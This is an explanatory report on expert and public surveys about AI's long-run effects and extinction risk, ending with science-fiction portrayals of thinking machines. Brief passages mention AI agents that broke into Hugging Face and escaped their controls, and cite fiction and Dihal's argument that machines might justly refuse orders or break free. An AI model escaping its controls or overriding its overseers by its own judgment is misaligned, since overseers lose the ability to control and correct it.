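Survey respondents also estimate the long-run effect of such machines by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the first edition, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst. By 2023 the median for the best outcome had fallen to 10%, while the median for the worst was still 5%.

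The format lets one person give weight to both extremes. Suppose a researcher assigns 30% to extremely good, 25% to good, 20% to neutral, 15% to bad and 10% to extremely bad. She thinks a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one, but she also sees a 10% chance of something like extinction. A reporter could truthfully call her an optimist or cite her answer as a warning.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, or about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

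A separate question is about the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In December 2024 the median answer was 10%. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

The median had doubled since 2023, but opinions changed less than that suggests. The average for the general question rose only about two percentage points. Because people like round numbers, a median tends to stay at 5% until half the sample answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across all wordings combined.

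That question covers both human extinction and people surviving without any power, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how much of each answer is for each outcome. Headlines about the 2023 survey nonetheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

These researchers don't agree on what to do either. When asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

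### Worried about what?

Researchers appear much less worried when they aren't asked directly about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers and answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

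AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a 4% response rate, but respondents to its own survey also worry more about other risks than about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the 2024 answers, 46% thought such an AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 83% for AI's help in spreading false information and 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

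The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the 2040s and still name deepfakes as her main concern, because deepfakes are already here. So the London result is evidence about researchers' priorities, and it doesn't show that they think the chance of catastrophe is negligible.

### The forecasters' panel

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict things. It has invited AI experts to join a standing panel, along with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Panellists make specific predictions, and the institute measures their accuracy over time.

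*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

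Someone who held both of the expert views would give AGI about a 40% chance by 2050, since 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4. The panel's date falls between the two answers that AI Impacts got from its own respondents, a good deal later than 2042 and much earlier than 2098. It is later than 2042 even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work and AI Impacts' covers every task.

The panel can't be taken to represent the whole field, because the institute chose whom to invite. Its advantage is that its forecasts are scored. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though perhaps not by much, since machines have often mastered a test long before they could do the job it was meant to represent.

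The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. This question is clearer than AI Impacts' because it only counts deaths. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek on Insider.gr, treats the panel as the best available attempt at a forecast. It says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but calls the odds worryingly high.

### Three smaller samples

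The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers. The highest estimates, between 60 and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

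Omni doesn't explain how the newspaper chose the 50 people it polled, so the proportions in each camp mean little. The three professors work in the same subject at the same university and may well have influenced one another. If so, their opinions count for less than three independent ones. The poll's most useful result may be that some people declined to give a number, which a survey that reports only a median would leave out.

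Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that respondents qualified by contributing to peer-reviewed papers or preprints, and that 44% were from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22% thought AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. But 52% said reaching it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

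Almost half of respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 9.7% expected an extremely negative effect. Thirty-eight percent chose deliberate misuse by people as the biggest risk of the next ten years, 28% chose effects on society such as concentrated power, and 20% chose misaligned AI. Thirty-nine percent wanted the most advanced AI development to go slower, and 16% wanted a temporary halt.

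In total, 55% of Cybernews' respondents chose slowing or pausing, compared with 34% who chose a slower pace in AI Impacts' answers of December 2024. Opinion may well have shifted, but these two polls can't show that it did, or that the summer's incidents were the cause. Cybernews asked what should happen, while AI Impacts asked what would make people optimistic. Cybernews' sample of 103 also wasn't random, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

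A third group works on AI's harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database and through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of these finished the survey. The rest volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the group saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers add safeguards. "Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very bad cyberattack could cost that much without killing anybody, so this 10% measures something very different from AI Impacts' 10%.

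### The estimates that made news

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, responded by estimating a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. This is a far stronger claim than the 10% median in AI Impacts' survey, because that figure has no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive.

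Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he finds absurdly high. Both spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers admit their sample isn't representative, because they approached people they knew, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

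Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (IBTimes Australia) also quotes him as saying "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no percentage but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

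These are personal judgements. People inside the companies may know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, which is a good reason to listen to them. But news outlets are also more likely to report high estimates, and a safety researcher who put the chance at one in a thousand would have had trouble getting coverage.

### Does "10%" mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk in "AI as Normal Technology", don't think anyone has the knowledge such numbers imply. They argued this in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire by counting fires in similar houses, but there are no earlier cases of machines wiping out a species like ours. Nor is there a theory of AI comparable to the laws of motion, which astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's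 path. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify someone to judge how a civilisation might end. Writing that judgement as a percentage doesn't make it more reliable.

The surveys provide some support for this. AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The general version covers every way that AI could cause the disaster, while another covers only human inability to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, but in 2023 the median answer was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the general one.

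In a more worrying experiment, Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those to the usual question.

Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that if someone believed the chance was one in a million, the natural whole number to write would be 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She also notes that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents. If careful thought about small probabilities lowered people's estimates, these respondents should give lower numbers.

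She accepts that the figures are rough but gives two reasons to collect them. First, the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments already have to guess at a technology's dangers when they decide to speed it up or regulate it. She would rather they used the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

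The first reason is convincing. The second justifies asking researchers, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Hanania observes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that on this question "the field can't agree on anything". If some experts put the chance at 1% and others at 25%, at least one group must be badly wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute tests people on questions with nearer answers, such as how much AI Americans will use at work in 2030. A good record on those questions is a reason to take a forecaster more seriously, but they are very different from questions about extinction. A single outcome can't show whether a 10% forecast was right, and if extinction happens, there may be nobody left to check. The survey figures are good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably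 show how large it is.

### Where experts and the public part ways

The Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts the same questions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew found the just over 1,000 experts through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences, so they represent people active in the field, not everyone who knows about AI. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

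The gap between experts and the public was widest on work. Pew found that 73% of experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. Both groups were most positive about medical care, where much of the hope for superintelligence lies, with 84% of experts and 44% of the public expecting AI to help. The groups nearly agreed on elections, where about one in ten people in each expected AI to do any good.

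The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects and also expects AI to advance more slowly. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of cases on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI. Other possible reasons are that people who dislike AI rarely make a career of it and that experts' incomes depend on it. Ignorance does not fully explain the public's doubts. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier.

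One study compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic experts on 71 short scenarios, including "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging overall value. This suggests that better information about the risks would not completely close the gap, because an expert and a layperson who agreed on a scenario's risks and benefits could still disagree about its overall value.

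Brauner and colleagues found the two groups close together on AI that diagnoses illness and on criminals using AI. They were further apart on AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions. Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so each scenario was rated by only about 25 experts, and the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact gap on any one scenario.

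## What does the public hope for and fear?

Americans most often hope that AI will cure diseases, and most often fear that it will take away jobs. In polls since October 2025, the share of Americans alarmed that AI could destroy or threaten humanity has ranged from 27% to 73%, largely because pollsters ask about it in very different ways.

### Cures come first

The largest of these surveys comes from Anthropic (2026), which had the polling firm YouGov question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's was the most common choice, at 48%, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36%. Technological progress and an easier life tied at 23%. Providing therapy and relieving loneliness came last.

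Ending poverty isn't among these top three hopes. The third got 23%, so any hope lower on the list got no more than that. Pollsters also give people few chances to mention poverty. In October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked whether AI would "help us solve complex problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change". Sixty percent thought this likely, but the question didn't mention poverty.

An American who can pick only three options may well choose the disease that killed her mother over the poverty of people she will never meet. These polls covered only Americans, and people in extreme poverty might choose differently.

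Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in finding that cures top the public's hopes. But it also published unfavorable findings, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology, fewer than trust the federal government. Other pollsters have also found hope for medicine. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentioned benefits to medical advances in its headline, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports some optimism about medical discoveries, though its other results are gloomy. Anthropic's interest therefore probably doesn't explain why cures came first.

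People who hope AI will help cure diseases don't necessarily want to rely on it alone for medical care. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a person.

### Jobs, and the ability to think

Anthropic measured fears differently from hopes. Respondents went through 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Because respondents could flag as many harms as they liked, the 64% who worried about job loss can't be compared with the 48% who chose cures.

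Job loss was the most common fear in every state and in both main parties. The second was cognitive dependency, with 56% of respondents worried that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think for themselves. Misinformation came third at 52%, and no other harm worried a majority. When Americans raise the prospect of their own poverty, they mostly describe it as a fear of losing work.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told AP that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. Most workers have been less worried about their own jobs. According to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, YouGov found in late 2024 that 72% of Americans weren't concerned that AI would cost them their job or cut their hours. Quinnipiac's 2025 poll also found that people expected job losses but workers didn't expect to lose their own jobs.

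People can consistently expect AI to eliminate jobs and expect to keep their own. If AI eliminates one job in ten, the first expectation is right, and the second is right for nine in ten workers.

Dependency shows a similar gap. A lawyer in Israel who uses AI to review contracts, quoted in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, feared losing the ability to read unaided and added, "Thinking was the last frontier." But when Anthropic asked Americans how they would cope if AI became unavailable tomorrow, about a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Anthropic concludes that people mostly fear a dependency they don't yet have. Worry may also have led some people to use AI less and so avoid becoming dependent.

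Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never use it. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already liked it may have been quicker to take it up. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

People are also more pessimistic about AI when questions move further from their own experience. Yahoo/YouGov found that 58% of Americans had used a chatbot, and only 15% of those users described the experience as mostly negative. Of all respondents, 32% expected AI's eventual effect on their own lives to be mostly negative, and 47% expected the same for humanity as a whole. Just 10% expected a mostly positive effect on humanity.

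The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 49% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% said it was that risky for the average American.

One explanation is that people judge their own lives from experience but rely on the news to judge humanity's future. The gloomier view of humanity's future could still be right, because a chatbot's ability to write good emails is no evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

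### Misuse worries people more than rebellion

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Anthropic's survey also found that more people worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". These polls used three different methods and all put misuse ahead, so this is one of the more reliable findings about public opinion. The finding also came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, when the danger from autonomous agents had been in the news.

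Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a Politico poll from the same month, about half thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Only 26% called the warnings marketing. People can believe that the executives' fear is sincere and still not want them in charge of the technology.

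### From 27% to 73%

The lowest and highest figures for catastrophe come from very different questions. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that a rogue AI destroying civilisation came last among the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey, at 27%. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

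Several other polls fall between these two or match the lower one. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the detailed results of Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First carried out. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports a Russian poll by the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science. Quotation marks in the table show a pollster's own words, translated for the Russian poll.

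| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that this prediction will come true "at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Anthropic | 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 Americans aged 16+ | Which of 20 harms concern you personally, and how much? | 27% worried about rogue AI |
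| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Do you worry that AI will act on its own to harm people? | Most do |
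| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| AP-NORC, in AP | October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
| Russian Field, in Komsomolskaya Pravda | 3–6 November 2026 | 1,800 Russian adults | Are fears that AI may escape human control "more justified or more exaggerated"? | 59% justified |

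Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity could count as alarmed in some of these polls and not in others. She would tell Yahoo/YouGov that this was unlikely. She could reasonably tell Politico that the risk was moderate, or even significant, because 5% is very high for the end of the world. And she would almost certainly tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned.

In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 63% see at least a moderate one. Common Dreams used the largest figure in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The figure is correct, but 26 of the 63 points come from people who chose "moderate", and a person can rate a risk as moderate without fearing it.

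"Concerned" is an even weaker standard. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they were concerned about AI in general, and 35% that they were excited about it, so at least 15% must have said both. The rest of Quinnipiac's sentence matters too, because "could potentially threaten" also covers many outcomes that the human race would survive. In YouGov's poll of late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, about half of Quinnipiac's 73%, although both polls counted people who were very or somewhat concerned. Some of the difference may be a real change over 22 months.

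Anthropic's figure of 27% looks low, given that the survey counted people who were only "somewhat worried". Respondents first had to select rogue AI as a personal concern from a list that also included losing their jobs and being spied on. Someone who had already selected six harms more immediate than rogue AI may have skipped it.

Wording explains less of the gap between Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and The Argument's 27%, since both polls asked whether the disaster was likely. Yahoo/YouGov set no deadline and offered no "not sure" option, so undecided people had to choose a side or skip the question. It also surveyed all adults, while The Argument surveyed registered voters. Even so, a 26-point difference is a good reason not to rely on either number alone.

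In polls, between a quarter and a half of Americans say that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and a clear majority say that the possibility is worth worrying about.

### People who expect both outcomes

Yahoo/YouGov asked the same 1,770 people about five predictions, so their answers can be compared. Out of every 100 people, 60 thought it likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer, and 40 didn't. Fifty-three thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. At most 40 of those 53 can come from the group that didn't expect cures, so at least 13 people expected both. In general, when *a* percent say yes to one question and *b* percent to another, the smallest possible overlap is

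*a* + *b* − 100

The largest is the smaller of the two percentages, so anywhere from 13% to 53% of Americans expected both. (Rounding could move these limits by about a point.)

A person can consistently hope that AI will end disease and fear that it will take over, because it could cure cancer in one decade and destroy humanity in the next. Many AI researchers also give some weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

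Another pair of answers is harder to reconcile. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% thought both were likely.

A careful respondent could defend this, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their controls without being more intelligent than people in general. But in the statement, the cause of the loss of control is intellectual advancement, and it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans had worked out how a machine could be too advanced to control yet never more intelligent than people.

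Fifty-three percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47% expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative. So at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but didn't expect its effect to be mostly negative.

Most likely, many people judged each statement separately and agreed that it sounded plausible. Between 53% and 64% agreed with each of the five predictions, even though some are hard to reconcile with others, and "somewhat likely" was the most common answer to every one. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The lack of a "not sure" option made this worse. On the previous question, about humanity as a whole, 13% had chosen it.

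These opinions are not very settled. The general unease is real, because it appears in every poll however the pollster asks, but many people don't seem to base it on a definite forecast. A differently worded question, a good argument or a week of frightening news could change their answers.

People can also believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. Jain reports that 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else who ranked AI in their top two, so the belief made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

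The title of Jain's piece says that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. With only two choices, a voter who is struggling to pay rent may leave out something she cares about deeply. Others may feel helpless. Theusch, the truck driver, worries mainly about his job, but he also brought up *The Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

The same caution applies to polls that ask about fear directly. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* covers Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which questioned 1,221 adults in April 2026. The survey found that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics, and 51.8% that someone they loved would become seriously ill. Few people would worry equally about both, but the survey measures how many people have a fear much better than how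 strong it is.

### How opinion moved in 2026

Pollsters can tell whether opinion has changed only by asking the same question more than once. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm than good |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

In *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, Birnbaum also reports that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. The March poll had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points, so both increases are too large to be chance, but the small fall by September could be.

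Opinion had therefore turned before the summer. The attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings from AI company staff did not make Americans noticeably more pessimistic about AI in their daily lives. They may have made people more afraid of catastrophe, but the polls here can't establish that. The Argument's 27% in June and Quinnipiac's 73% in September can't be compared directly because the two polls asked different questions.

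Other polls are consistent with an early turn in opinion. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March, in which 57% thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April Fox News poll in which 56% of voters said AI mostly hurts job creation and 21% said it helps.

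Americans became more pessimistic about AI without feeling better informed about it. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports that 47% felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% in March 2026. News about jobs and disputes over data centres are more plausible causes than a change in how informed people felt. In March 2026, 65% opposed building a data centre in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

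AI entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time in 2026, according to Gazzetta's headline. This may not be another trend, because 2026 was also the first year in which Chapman's researchers asked specifically about AI. The fears could have been just as common in 2025.

### Slow down, pause or stop?

Americans' views on whether to slow or stop AI development seemed to differ across three polls from September 2026. Politico found that 48% supported pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% supported continuing it. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

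The answer choices explain much of this. Politico's respondents could choose only between a pause and carrying on, so those who preferred a slower pace could not say so. Quinnipiac included a slower pace as an option, and it was the most popular answer. The word "completely" also makes stopping sound permanent, while Quinnipiac's version ends once the systems have passed a safety check. Together, the polls show that a large majority favors slower development and that far fewer people support ending it.

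Hope partly explains the public's reluctance to stop AI development. CBS News found that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the United States must develop it faster than China. In AP's poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

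Regulation is popular even when the question mentions a drawback. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. Few policies get this much support, though standards are easy to support before anyone has specified what they require.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what to do about AI than about how dangerous it is. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 44% of Trump voters supported a pause, compared with 58% of Harris voters. AP found a wider gap over the speed of AI development, which about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans considered too fast.

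### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most countries. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, but only 16% of South Koreans were. American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion. Translated words such as "concerned" may also be stronger in some languages than in others.

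Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Job loss and cognitive dependency were among their leading fears, as in Anthropic's American survey. Everyone interviewed had agreed to talk to Claude about AI, so despite covering many countries, the study left out people who avoid AI or can't afford a device to use it on.

In the Russian poll of November 2026, 18% of respondents said fears of losing control of AI were definitely justified and 41% said they were more justified than not. The total is 59%, although Komsomolskaya Pravda reported "over 60%". 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% couldn't say. Excluding the undecided, 66% (59 ÷ 90) thought the fears justified, close to the 63% of Americans who told Yahoo/YouGov that AI would probably become too advanced to control.

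That similarity is weaker than it looks, because the polls were a year apart and a Russian who thinks a disaster is unlikely could still say the fear of it is justified.

Older people are more worried than younger people in Russia, but less worried in the United States. Among Russians aged 18 to 29, 49% thought the fears were justified, compared with 68% of those over 60. In the United States, AP found that people under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI development than people aged 60 or older. Differences between the questions may explain some of this. The Russian question was only about control, while a young American who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about getting a first job.

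## What does science fiction say about thinking machines?

*The Terminator* (1984), the film that the truck driver Ron Theusch brought up, is about a defence computer that starts a nuclear war and hunts down the survivors. Machines that turn on their makers are probably the most famous in science fiction. But plenty of others are loyal servants, and a few govern people kindly or leave them.

Stories about thinking machines are far older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) traces them back to Homer's *Iliad*, in which the disabled god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who can think, speak and help him in his forge. In a later Greek epic, a bronze giant called Talos defends Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. These are the kinds of machines people would like to have, obedient servants and tireless soldiers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the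 word "robot" comes from, the robots destroy their creators.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, University of Cambridge researchers who study stories about AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction from the English-speaking West for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the hopes and fears in these works into four pairs. This classification shows which ideas recur, but not how common each one is in fiction as a whole. A survey of Chinese or Nigerian works might have produced different pairs.

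In each pair, the hope turns into the fear when people lose control.

"Immortality" is the hope that AI will help people live much longer, and "inhumanity" is the fear that they will lose their identity in the process. The film *Transcendence*, which prompted the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues, contains both. A dying scientist survives as a computer program and uses tiny machines to heal the sick and injured, but he can then take control of his patients' bodies.

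"Ease" is a life free of work, and "obsolescence" is the fear of becoming redundant. In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops*, people live alone in underground rooms, where a vast machine supplies food, air and conversation. Nobody understands the whole machine any more, so nobody can repair it when it fails.

"Gratification" means that machines fulfil people's desires, and "alienation" means that people stop needing one another. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman* (1816), a student falls in love with Olimpia, an automaton who listens to him for hours and never argues, and he neglects his more critical fiancée. He doesn't know that Olimpia is a machine or that her makers control her, and the discovery drives him to madness and suicide.

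"Dominance" means power over other people, and "uprising" is the fear that the machines providing it will turn on their owners. In *The Terminator*, the American military gives Skynet, a computer defence network, control of the country's weapons for protection, then loses control of both Skynet and the weapons.

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* offers some independent support for the emphasis on control. It describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that found control, or the loss of it, to be a recurring theme in films about AI.

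In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the four pairs on 1,078 people in Britain, presenting the eight hopes and fears as separate statements. They meant the statement that AI might become the perfect friend, always ready to listen, to be wholly positive, but 30% of people were concerned by it and only 11% were excited. They think people saw the fear behind the hope, which is plausible for friendship. The survey is weaker evidence for the scheme as a whole, because the statement about obsolescence accidentally mentioned relationships, which blurred it with alienation, and because 44% of people had heard of an uprising, compared with 30% for the paired hope of dominance.

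In this scheme, ending disease comes under the hope of immortality, and takeover comes under the fear of uprising. The two belong to different pairs, so the scheme itself gives no reason to think that a machine that cures cancer would also seize power. Ending poverty isn't one of the four hopes, although ease comes close. Dihal has a more general argument that does link the end of disease to takeover.

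### Able to help, able to refuse

In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal argues that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also give it the autonomy to choose not to. A robot that could run a household would have to notice problems nobody had mentioned, weigh them up and decide what to do, and it might decide to do something other than serve the household. Cave and Dihal describe the underlying hope as a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

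Machines in fiction sometimes refuse human demands without being sinister. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* mentions Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, about a military supercomputer that stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical. In a 1989 episode of *Star Trek*, the android Data refuses to let a scientist take him apart to learn how to copy him, and a hearing has to decide whether he is a person or property. Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* compares robot revolts with slave rebellions and suggests that an intelligent machine might be justified in trying to break free.

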